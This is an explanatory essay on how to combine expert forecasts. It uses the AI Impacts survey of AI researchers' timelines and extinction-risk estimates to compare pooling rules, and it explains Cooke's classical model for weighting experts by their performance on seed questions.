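Even if every researcher on AI Impacts' list had replied, somebody would still have to combine thousands of answers into one date or percentage. Different reasonable methods of doing this can produce dates that are decades apart.

For its timing questions, AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. In December 2024, it published a reanalysis of the 2023 data in which Tom Adamczewski changed these steps to see which ones affect the results.

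### Fitting a curve to three answers

Respondents give probabilities in the fixed-years framing and years in the fixed-probabilities framing, so their raw answers can't be averaged together. Fitting a full curve to each person's answers solves this. It also makes survey rounds comparable, even though "in 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 round and 2043 in the next.

The drawback is that a gamma curve usually can't match all three answers. Grace and colleagues used the gamma curve that minimises

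(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²,

where each p is a probability from the respondent's answers and each q is the curve's probability for the same year. This formula treats a gap of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who saw a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%. That is a gap of only ten points, but it turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 7,000 to 1. The respondent had left a real chance of failure, and the curve practically rules it out.

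When a gamma curve can't fit all three points, this method tends to match two of them closely and give up on the third, which in the worst cases is always the 10% or the 90% answer. Adamczewski estimates informally that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He recommends minimising the log loss instead, which for each point is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

This penalty becomes very large if the curve gives a probability near 0% or 100% and the respondent didn't. He also tried more flexible curves of his own design, which pass through all three points exactly.

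Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. So the gamma curves misrepresent some individuals' views, especially about what they consider very likely or unlikely, but they aren't why the survey's headline date is 2047.

### Adamczewski's dates

The table shows when the combined forecast reaches each probability.

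| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, both questions together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

For FAOL, Grace and colleagues published 2116 where AI Impacts' reanalysis has 2110, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

Adamczewski made four changes and rated his confidence that each was an improvement. Replacing the average curve with a median curve changes the numbers a lot, but his confidence in it is "very low". He has high confidence in the flexible curves, which make little difference. He has moderate confidence in merging the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, which greatly affects how people understand the results. He has very high confidence only in showing the range of individual forecasts around the combined one, which doesn't change any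 of the dates in the table.

Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from merging the two questions, because Adamczewski reports that his method gives nearly the same 50% years as the original when he analyses HLMI and FAOL separately. The median mainly affects the early and late parts of the curve. Under the original method, the forecast probability takes 79 years to rise from 20% to 80% for HLMI and 792 years for FAOL. In Adamczewski's merged forecast, it takes 55 years.

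Whether to merge the questions is debatable. Adamczewski argues that people will remember only one headline date, and would pick whichever of two suited their preconceptions. He adds that the original analysis already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. But those two formats use the same definition, whereas only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. It is therefore hard to say exactly what has a 50% chance of happening by 2073, and the date is best read as a compromise between two sets of answers that nobody has reconciled.

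### When opinion is skewed or split

A median curve shows the middle of the respondents' probabilities for each year. Suppose five researchers give FAOL chances of 0%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 80% for some early year. The median is 2%, but the 80% answer pulls the mean up to 18.6%. For a much later year, they give 20%, 90%, 98%, 99% and 100%. The median is now 98%, but the 20% answer pulls the mean down to 81.4%.

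Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. The median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so it looks more confident. The median doesn't depend on how far the minority's answers are from the middle, so the curve's shape isn't evidence that the researchers are surer than the mean curve suggests.

The mean has the opposite problem. If more than a fifth of the individual curves stay near zero, the mean can't reach 80%, however certain everyone else is. The year 2843 in the table is therefore largely due to people who expect FAOL extremely late or never.

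For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, the probabilities form two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, and neither the mean nor the median summarises them well. If 51 of 100 researchers say 2% and 49 say 98%, the mean is 49%, which is far from anyone's answer, and the median is 2%. If two of the sceptics switch to 98%, the mean rises only to 51%, but the median jumps to 98%. Opinion on HLMI is less polarised, and its curves don't show two such clusters in any year.

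Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works badly because "never" counts as 100 million years, so one such answer among a thousand would add 100,000 years to the average. Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether it is applied to the years or to the probabilities. This is convenient but isn't evidence that the median gives better forecasts.

### Rules for pooling probabilities

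Suppose that n people give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the same event. The arithmetic mean is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

If n is even, the median is the midpoint of the middle two answers.

To get the geometric mean of odds, one first converts each probability to odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1/9. One then multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root,

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

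and turns the result back into a probability, O / (1 + O).

Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%. A common method is to raise the pooled odds, O, to a power *a* greater than 1, which gives a probability of O^a / (1 + O^a).

Adamczewski uses two pairs of forecasts to show how much the choice can matter:

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
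| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the top row, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. Their product is 1/891, the square root of that is about 1/30, and the probability comes to 3.2%. Extremizing with *a* = 1.5 would lower it further, to 0.6%. In the bottom row, one forecaster's probability is ten times lower. The arithmetic mean falls by less than half a percentage point, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than two thirds. (With only two forecasts, the median is the same as the arithmetic mean.)

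The right rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If she thinks that exactly one of them is right, and has no idea which, the probability is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. The arithmetic mean is also the cautious choice when a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose one engineer gives a footbridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a billion. Hardly anyone would cross before finding out why the first engineer was so worried, even though the geometric mean of odds is only about 1 in 32,000.

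The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each forecast reflects real evidence. An expert who says 0.1% instead of 1% has presumably seen evidence that the event is much less likely, but the arithmetic mean barely reflects the difference. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, another forum post, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it is the only rule under which a group updates on new evidence as a single rational person would. Suppose both experts in the top row learn something that multiplies the odds by ten. With the geometric mean of odds, the group's forecast becomes 25% whether the experts update before or after their forecasts are pooled. With the arithmetic mean, it becomes 31% if they update first and 37% if they pool first.

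But if the 0.1% forecast was careless, the geometric mean gives that forecaster a lot of influence. The same post advises leaving out badly calibrated outliers where possible, and otherwise using a method less sensitive to them, such as the median.

Extremizing is appropriate when people have different evidence that points the same way. Eric Neyman explains this in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) with a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each correctly concludes that the chance of heads next time is 2/3. The right pooled forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 3/4 if they saw different flips, because then the coin has landed heads twice. All the averages above give 2/3 in both cases. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) develops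 the connection between extremizing and differences in what forecasters know.

Averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one. This is a result by Ranjan and Gneiting, which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes in its review of pooling methods. The coin also illustrates it, since each expert's 2/3 is well calibrated and so their average is 2/3 too. But when each has seen a different flip land heads, the next flip lands heads three times in four.

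AI researchers read many of the same papers and use many of the same models, so much of their evidence overlaps. This is a reason not to extremize their combined forecast by much, although staff at the leading companies know some things that others don't.

The geometric mean of odds is also hard to use on the ESPAI answers in practice. If anyone says 0%, the pooled probability is 0% whatever the others say, unless somebody says 100%, which makes the result undefined. Many respondents gave 0% or 100% to the timing questions, and many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year. One can replace extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends on the replacement. For the five invented answers used earlier (0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%), whose arithmetic mean is 16.2%, the geometric mean of odds is 3.9% if 0.1% replaces the zero and 1.6% if 0.001% does. A respondent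 who writes 0% probably hasn't considered whether she means 0.1% or 0.001%.

Adamczewski tried several such limits on the timing data. The arithmetic mean roughly matched the geometric mean of odds when he treated every probability below about 10% as 10% and every probability above about 90% as 90%. He considers this far too drastic because half the respondents were asked about exactly those probabilities.

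### Tests on resolved questions

Researchers usually test pooling rules with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The arithmetic mean comes with a guarantee here, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains for repeated forecasts by an AI system. The score of the mean forecast can't be worse than the average of the individual scores. In fact,

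score of the mean = average individual score − variance of the forecasts.

If the forecasts are 1% and 10% and the event doesn't happen, the individual scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, which average 0.00505. The mean forecast of 5.5% does better, scoring 0.003025. Whatever happens, the mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, so we already know that the mean forecast for HLMI will do at least as well as the respondents' average score. But it could still be a bad forecast, and other rules for combining the answers might score better.

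*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* cites two large comparisons in which the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. One covered about 850 resolved questions on the prediction site Metaculus. With every forecaster counted equally, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.138 for the arithmetic mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds. Extremizing the geometric mean made it very slightly worse, at 0.131. In the other comparison, on geopolitical questions, extremizing helped. The post therefore recommends extremizing only for groups whose pooled forecasts have been underconfident.

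How the forecasts were combined mattered much less in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which tested an AI system on 1,610 questions. The mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, while a single forecast scored 0.1182. The small gap between mean and median is unsurprising, since ten runs of one system are unlikely to disagree as widely as AI researchers do.

These results slightly favour the geometric mean of odds and strongly favour pooling over relying on one person. Weighting people by their track records seems to matter more than the choice of rule. Whether the results apply to AI risk is less clear. The rules give similar answers when forecasts are moderate. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 45% and the geometric mean of odds is 44.5%. The answers differ much more when some people give tiny probabilities and others give large ones, as they do on extinction,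 and the rules can't be tested on extinction questions because none have resolved.

### A risk of 5% or 16%

AI Impacts published both the median and the mean for each of its 2023 questions about catastrophe:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction-level outcome from inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
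| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 9% |

People who cite the survey often give only the mean or only the median, and sometimes they confuse them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives only the mean of 14.4% for the version of the question with a deadline. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports the median of 5% for the same question but calls it the mean. Someone who read both would think the average had nearly tripled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does better by quoting both the median and the mean.

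The median better shows what a typical AI researcher thinks, because a few very high answers can't change it. Most respondents gave a figure below the mean of 16.2%, so the mean would mislead here.

But the median can stay the same even when the answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

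The mean is more useful to a policymaker who is deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk and has no reason to trust one researcher more than another. The expected benefit of a precaution is proportional to the probability of the disaster, so she should average the answers, giving each equal weight. Using the median would be a mistake because it would still be 5% if everyone who answered more than 5% had said 99%.

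But trusting everyone equally is a strong assumption. At least half of the answers were 5% or less, so the rest must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. If those high answers are careless, the mean is too high. For example, if one respondent in twenty misread the question and wrote 95% instead of 5%, correcting those answers would lower the mean to 11.7% and leave the median unchanged. If the policymaker thinks each answer reflects separate evidence, she has a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds. The result would probably be lower than 16.2%, but it would depend heavily on how she handles answers of 0%.

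So 5% is a reasonable summary of researchers' opinions, and 16.2% is a reasonable input to a decision if one accepts the assumption of equal trust, though neither figure measures the danger itself.

Either figure should also be reported with the spread of answers. A mean of 16.2% could arise because everyone said 16.2%, or because about one person in six was certain of catastrophe and the others ruled it out. In the second case, one group would be badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out which. The actual answers were between these extremes, with 47% of respondents giving a probability of 10% or more.

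*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* suggests reporting the number of forecasts and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which are the values that 10%, 50% and 90% of forecasts fall at or below. Anyone can calculate these for ESPAI because AI Impacts publishes the anonymised answers. For timing, Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves, since a band covering 95% of them would fill almost the whole chart. His merged forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but a quarter of the researchers put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

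## Testing experts and weighting them by their scores

AI Impacts gives every respondent's curve the same weight, however well or badly that person judges uncertain quantities. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts first. In his method, analysts ask a panel of experts some questions whose answers the analysts can check, then give more weight to the members who do well. Cooke named it the classical model because the scoring resembles a classical hypothesis test. It is a form of structured expert judgment, the formal questioning of small expert panels, and analysts have used it to estimate risks from nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and contaminated food.

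### How the classical model works

A seed question is one whose answer the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the expert doesn't. It should come from the expert's own field. Cooke notes in *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) that the average panel has 11 experts and 14 seed questions.

Experts answer each question by giving their 5%, 50% (median) and 95% quantiles, which are the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

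Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true values should fall into the four intervals in about those proportions. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, measure the mismatch with

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)],

where N is the number of seed questions and each s is the share of true values that fell in that interval. An empty interval adds nothing. The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. If the expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, it roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value from that distribution, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. A score near zero means that the expert's probabilities are very unlikely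 to be right.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla predict the best score, in percent, that any AI system will get next year on each of ten tests. All three give a median of 50 every time. Ana's 5% and 95% quantiles are always 30 and 70, Ben's are 45 and 55, and Carla's are 10 and 90. One result is below 30, four are between 30 and 50, four are between 50 and 70, and one is above 70, so Ana's counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Eight of the ten results fall outside Ben's range, four on each side, so his counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4. All ten fall inside Carla's range, so her counts are 0, 5, 5 and 0.

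For Ana the formula gives 20 × [0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)], or about 0.89, and the calibration score is 0.83. For Ben it gives 27.3, and the score is about 0.000005. Ben's best guesses were exactly as good as Ana's, but Ben was far too sure of them. Carla's score is 0.55. None of the results fell outside Carla's 90% intervals, which is not very surprising because only one in ten should.

Carla's intervals are so wide that they say very little, and the calibration score hardly reflects this. Cooke therefore added an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals. For one question it is

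0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

where each r is the share of the full range that the interval covers. The analyst makes the range wide enough to include everyone's quantiles and the true value, usually with an extra 10% at each end. (For quantities that vary by factors of ten or more, the analyst can measure the range on a logarithmic scale.) If the range here is 0 to 100, Ana's intervals cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of it, and the score is 0.55.

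An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Before any cutoff, the weights are:

| Expert | Counts | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 96% |
| Ben | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.76 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| Carla | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 4% |

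The panel's forecast for any other question is the weighted average of the three experts' probability distributions, using these weights. Ben has the highest information score but almost no influence, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores usually differ much less.

The analyst sets the cutoff by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. The cutoff also has a theoretical purpose, because Cooke proved that with one in place, experts who answer a large number of questions can maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe. The proof doesn't cover a panel with ten questions, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes critics' objection that the calibration score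 is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that always rewards honesty.

### Most experts fail the test

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected the scores of 530 experts from 49 panels held since 2006. About three quarters of them had a calibration score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. If they had all been perfectly calibrated, about one in twenty would have scored that low.

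These were professionals answering questions about their own fields, which is a reason not to take an individual expert's stated range at face value. The three quarters who failed were not necessarily ignorant, since Ben would fail too. As Cooke and Goossens tell experts who doubt they are the right people to ask, those with the most detailed knowledge are sometimes not the best at quantifying their uncertainty. AI researchers may be no better at it than volcanologists.

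Performance weighting has to improve on a plain average of the same experts, which already does much better than most of its members. Cooke and Goossens reviewed the Delft database, which covers 45 earlier panels, 521 experts and about 67,000 individual judgments. The equal-weight average had a calibration score as poor as 0.05 or less in only 7 of the 45 panels, compared with 12 for the best single expert. Overconfident experts tend to be confident about different values, so averaging their distributions gives a result wide enough to contain the truth more often.

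In the Delft database, the performance-weighted forecast nearly always had a combined score (calibration times information) at least as high as those of the equal-weight average and the best expert. It scored higher than both in 27 panels. In another 15, one expert got all the weight, so the weighted forecast and the best expert were the same. Equal weights scored highest in one panel and the best expert in two.

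But this was an easy test, because Cooke and Goossens scored the weights on the same seed questions they had used to calculate them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism, and adds that Cooke and Goossens judged the winner by the same product of scores that determines the weights. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well the weights would perform on new questions.

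### Results on unseen questions

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well the method performs on questions that aren't used to set the weights. Analysts can rarely test this on the questions they care about, because they consult experts when nobody can observe the answer. Clemen instead removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels, but they would win at least nine by chance alone about one time in five.

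Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's numbers and found them correct, but argued that the procedure may be biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke later illustrated the bias with a coin. One expert says it lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, and their average forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then scores this forecast on the removed tail. The same happens in reverse for each head. Over ten tosses, the likelihood of the results under the combined forecast is about a hundred times too low, although neither expert was better than the other.

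Cooke's own test split the seed questions in half, calculated weights from one half and predicted the other, and then swapped the halves. Thirteen panels had enough seeds for this, which gave 26 comparisons. Performance weights won 20 of them. That many wins would happen by chance about once in 200 times if the comparisons were independent. (Cooke's figure of 0.0012 is actually the chance of 21 or more.)

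Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani went further in 2014 and tried every possible way of dividing the seed questions between calculating the weights and testing them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used their code on 33 newer panels. They preferred to calculate weights from 80% of the seeds, because weights based on only a few questions vary a lot. A panel with ten seeds has 45 possible sets of eight, and each set leaves two questions for the test. Cooke and colleagues then extended this analysis to 49 panels, including the same 33.

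| Analysis | Questions held back | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | one at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke, 2008 | half | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 |

Performance weights beat equal weights in most panels, though by less than the original database suggested. In the 33 newer panels, the combined score with performance weights was typically 3.36 times as high as with equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, and 1.44 times as high on the 20% of questions held back. Across all 49 panels, the ratio on held-back questions was 1.63. Results varied a lot between panels, with Colson and Cooke's largest ratio at about 7.5, while in a panel called San Diego equal weights scored more than twice as well as performance weights.

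Independent researchers have been less enthusiastic. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 of the Delft panels but none when they extended their analysis to 40. Lin and Cheng removed one question at a time, as Clemen had, and Colson and Cooke say that some of their figures differ greatly from those in the Delft database. Flandoli and colleagues examined five datasets and generally found that performance weights were better calibrated than equal weights. Cooke contributed to most of the favourable analyses, but the data are public, and performance weights are very unlikely to have won in 42 of 49 panels by chance.

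### What performance weighting improves

Most of the improvement comes from narrower intervals. On held-back questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average calibration score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). The performance-weighted forecasts still scored better overall because they were more informative. Colson and Cooke put the difference in information at about a factor of two, which Cooke and colleagues say is roughly equivalent to halving the width of a 90% interval.

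Whether a narrower range is worth slightly worse calibration depends on the decision. A ministry planning flood defences may find it useful to know that a dike will probably fail at between 4 and 5 metres of water, rather than between 3.5 and 5.5. For a risk whose worst cases matter most, the same trade could be a mistake. The combined score doesn't distinguish between these uses.

There is less evidence that performance weighting improves the best guess. Cooke and colleagues compared forecasts with the true values for 570 predictions. The typical error of the plain average of the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times that of the median of the equal-weight distribution. They call the 1.65 figure a 65% reduction in error, but it is a reduction of 39%, since 1/1.65 is about 0.61. Equal weighting achieves most of that reduction,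 and switching from it to performance weighting cuts the error by only about 11%. The performance weights were apparently calculated from the same questions, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. An earlier experiment that Cooke mentions in *Response to discussants* found no significant difference between the two methods in how close the medians were to the true values.

The larger gain comes from asking experts how uncertain they are and averaging their whole probability distributions. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average of medians, but they have limited effect on an average of probabilities.

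AI Impacts already averages whole curves, so it has probably gained most of the improvement that the classical model could bring to a median date such as 2047. Performance weighting might help more with the range around that date, which is very wide.

In later work with the same kind of data, Cooke goes further and concludes that people who want better forecasts should "look for better experts not bigger crowds". *Wisdom or Madness* covers 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 seed questions. When Cooke averaged the experts' medians, the mean error was more than 23,000 times the true value. Using only the best-calibrated expert in each panel reduced this to 6.3 times.

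A few very large misses produce the figure of 23,000, and Cooke identified the best expert after seeing the answers, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing one. Still, adding people doesn't guarantee a better average. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulated data to show that when extreme values are common enough, an average may never stabilize, no matter how many forecasts it includes. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because nobody can answer more than 100%, but it can't correct an error that most of the crowd shares.

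### Skill or luck

Weighting experts by their scores is pointless if the scores differ only because some experts were lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck explained the differences by randomly redistributing the answers to each seed question among a panel's experts, so that each "scrambled expert" had a mixture of answers from different people. They did this 1,000 times per panel. If only luck separated the experts, the original panel should look like a typical scrambled one.

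The original panel's average calibration score was above the scrambled median in 42 of the 49 panels. It was among the top 5% of scrambled results in 20 panels, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone may explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of panels. In the rest, some experts really were better than others at judging uncertainty, at least for questions of the same kind on the same occasion.

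They go on to argue that this refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even when ten questions are too few to measure the differences well, and weighting then mostly adds noise. A perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so if two experts are both perfectly calibrated, one will score at least twice as high as the other about half the time, purely by luck.

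The weights can be very unstable as a result. Cooke reports that removing one question out of ten often changes the combined forecast's calibration score by a factor of two or three. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from different sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight on at least one set, and seven of them received no weight on some sets and all of it on others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but don't show that the weights in any one panel are reliable.

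Scrambling also showed that luck is an even poorer explanation for the very worst scores than for the very best. Seed questions may therefore be more useful for finding people to ignore than for picking one person to follow. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found something similar when it treated language models as the experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some models were unreliable, especially if only on certain subjects.

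*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared equal weights with weights based on past performance in forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States. For forecasts made by people, the result depended on how missing predictions were filled in. Under one method, performance weights made little difference to forecasts of cases and made forecasts of deaths worse. Under another, they improved both. The study didn't test Cooke's exact formula, but it shows that weighting by past performance doesn't always improve forecasts.

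### Choosing seed questions

Seed questions shouldn't test general knowledge. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that performance on "almanac questions", such as the population of a country, doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends asking for predictions rather than facts about the past, and distinguishes questions in the same field as the target from those in a neighbouring one. Using more seed questions gives better estimates of skill but takes more time. Cooke and Goossens find that experts tire after two hours, and most of the studies they reviewed took one to three person-months of work.

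Seed questions can fail even when they come from the right field. In a study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked pieces of debris that entered orbit in years between 1961 and 1986, and the target was the amount of debris over the next ten years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call the choice of seeds unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

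Traders at the Amsterdam stock exchange had the opposite problem. Each night they predicted the next day's opening price, and they had an excellent calibration score of 0.95, but their predictions were no better than a simple historical average. They knew how uncertain prices were but knew nothing useful beyond the closing price. A good score on seed questions can therefore show that a person judges uncertainty well without showing that they have any special insight.

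The chi-square test also assumes that the seeds are independent. When they are correlated, one mistake counts many times. In a study of how radioactive particles settle on the ground, 13 of the 14 true values were above the median of the equal-weight forecast, and its calibration score was 0.001. The experts may have made 13 separate errors, or they may have misjudged a single factor that affected all the measurements. If ten seeds were so closely linked that all the true values landed in the same interval, even a perfectly calibrated expert could score no more than about 0.001. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* shows mathematically that positive dependence makes the usual test fail experts too often.

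### Seed questions for AI

Cooke and Goossens distinguish several purposes for collecting expert opinion. One is a census, which shows the range of views in a community, as ESPAI does. Another is rational consensus, in which everyone agrees on a method before seeing the result and accepts its output as the group's estimate. They say rational consensus requires seed questions on which performance is relevant to the real question. If none exist, the analyst should fall back on one of the other purposes. They give "the proclivities of a god" as an example of a subject that has no experts in this sense.

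Experts can still be tested on AI, since plenty about it can be measured. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) is a useful example. It tested experts on past changes in food prices and asked them to predict future changes, so both tasks depended on much the same knowledge. A panel of AI experts could predict, a year ahead, how many of a fixed list of office tasks the best system will complete, what it will cost to run, how much electricity data centres will use, or what share of accountants will use AI every day. Experts could also estimate recent figures that the analyst has but hasn't published, which would save a year of waiting.

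Asking experts to predict the best system's results on ten benchmarks would be a poor test, because the results all depend on how fast AI is improving in general. If progress is rapid that year, the optimists will do well on all ten questions and the pessimists badly, and the analyst will learn only who guessed the overall pace correctly. A better set of questions would cover technical progress, prices, adoption, regulation and accidents.

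HLMI dates fit the classical model's format quite well because an arrival year is a quantity. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, experts already give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, so analysts could use the same test with expected shares of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. But skill at predicting next year may not carry over to predicting 2050.

Someone can do well on one-year questions by extending a trend line. But HLMI requires machines to do every task, and extending the trend in recent benchmark results can't show whether the last and hardest few will take two years or fifty. The space debris experts also expected a trend to continue. Over decades, the timing depends on wars, laws and investment too, and someone who predicts benchmarks well may know nothing about those.

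Other fields face milder versions of this problem. In a Dutch study of dikes, the seeds compared predicted with measured water levels about 2 metres above the baseline, and the target was the same comparison above 3.5 metres. An expert who understands the first has a good chance of understanding the second, because both concern water in the same places. In a study of property investments, the seeds were office rents in large Dutch cities, and the targets were rents for particular buildings a year later. The analysts could check those rents after a year, but nobody can soon check forecasts for 2050.

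Researchers could at least measure how quickly forecasting skill fades over longer periods by checking whether the people who did best on one-year questions also do best on three-year questions, and later on ten-year ones. If their advantage has disappeared by the third year, there is no reason to give them extra weight on a question about 2050. The case for extra weight is much stronger if the advantage lasts ten years, though it still requires some extrapolation.

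Agreement among researchers can't replace a test of this kind. Cooke's data in *Wisdom or Madness* show that agreement within a panel doesn't predict how well it performs. In poorly calibrated panels, the experts who agreed most with the others on interval width tended to have the worst scores.

### Why extinction is harder still

Extinction is a single event, so an expert gives one probability rather than three quantiles. The classical model has a version in which experts sort events into probability bins, but the bins Cooke and Goossens describe typically run from 10% to 90%, and most of the probabilities that matter for extinction are below 10%.

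Testing low probabilities takes many questions. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance to each of ten unrelated events and none of them happens. That would occur about 60% of the time if the real chance of each was 5%, and about 90% of the time if it was 1%, so the result hardly helps to tell the two apart. With sixty unrelated events, there would be a less than 5% chance that none happened if her probabilities were right. Sixty questions is far more than a panel usually answers, though organisers could divide them among a large group and check only the group's calibration.

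Another reason to run such a test is to check a suspicion among critics of ESPAI that researchers who write 5% may mean "very small". If the researchers also gave 5% to sixty unlikely things that could happen in AI next year, and hardly any of them happened, that would support the critics. If about three happened, that would suggest researchers can use small percentages properly, at least for ordinary events. But it wouldn't show that they know how likely extinction is, because a person can judge well how often companies go bankrupt or laws fail to pass and still have no relevant evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe.

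### The nearest attempts

The closest applications seem to be in cybersecurity. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) used the classical model to weight security experts, and one seed question was how many new types of ransomware had appeared over the previous year. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes performance weighting and related methods as standard in high-stakes fields, while quantitative modelling of AI risk is only emerging.

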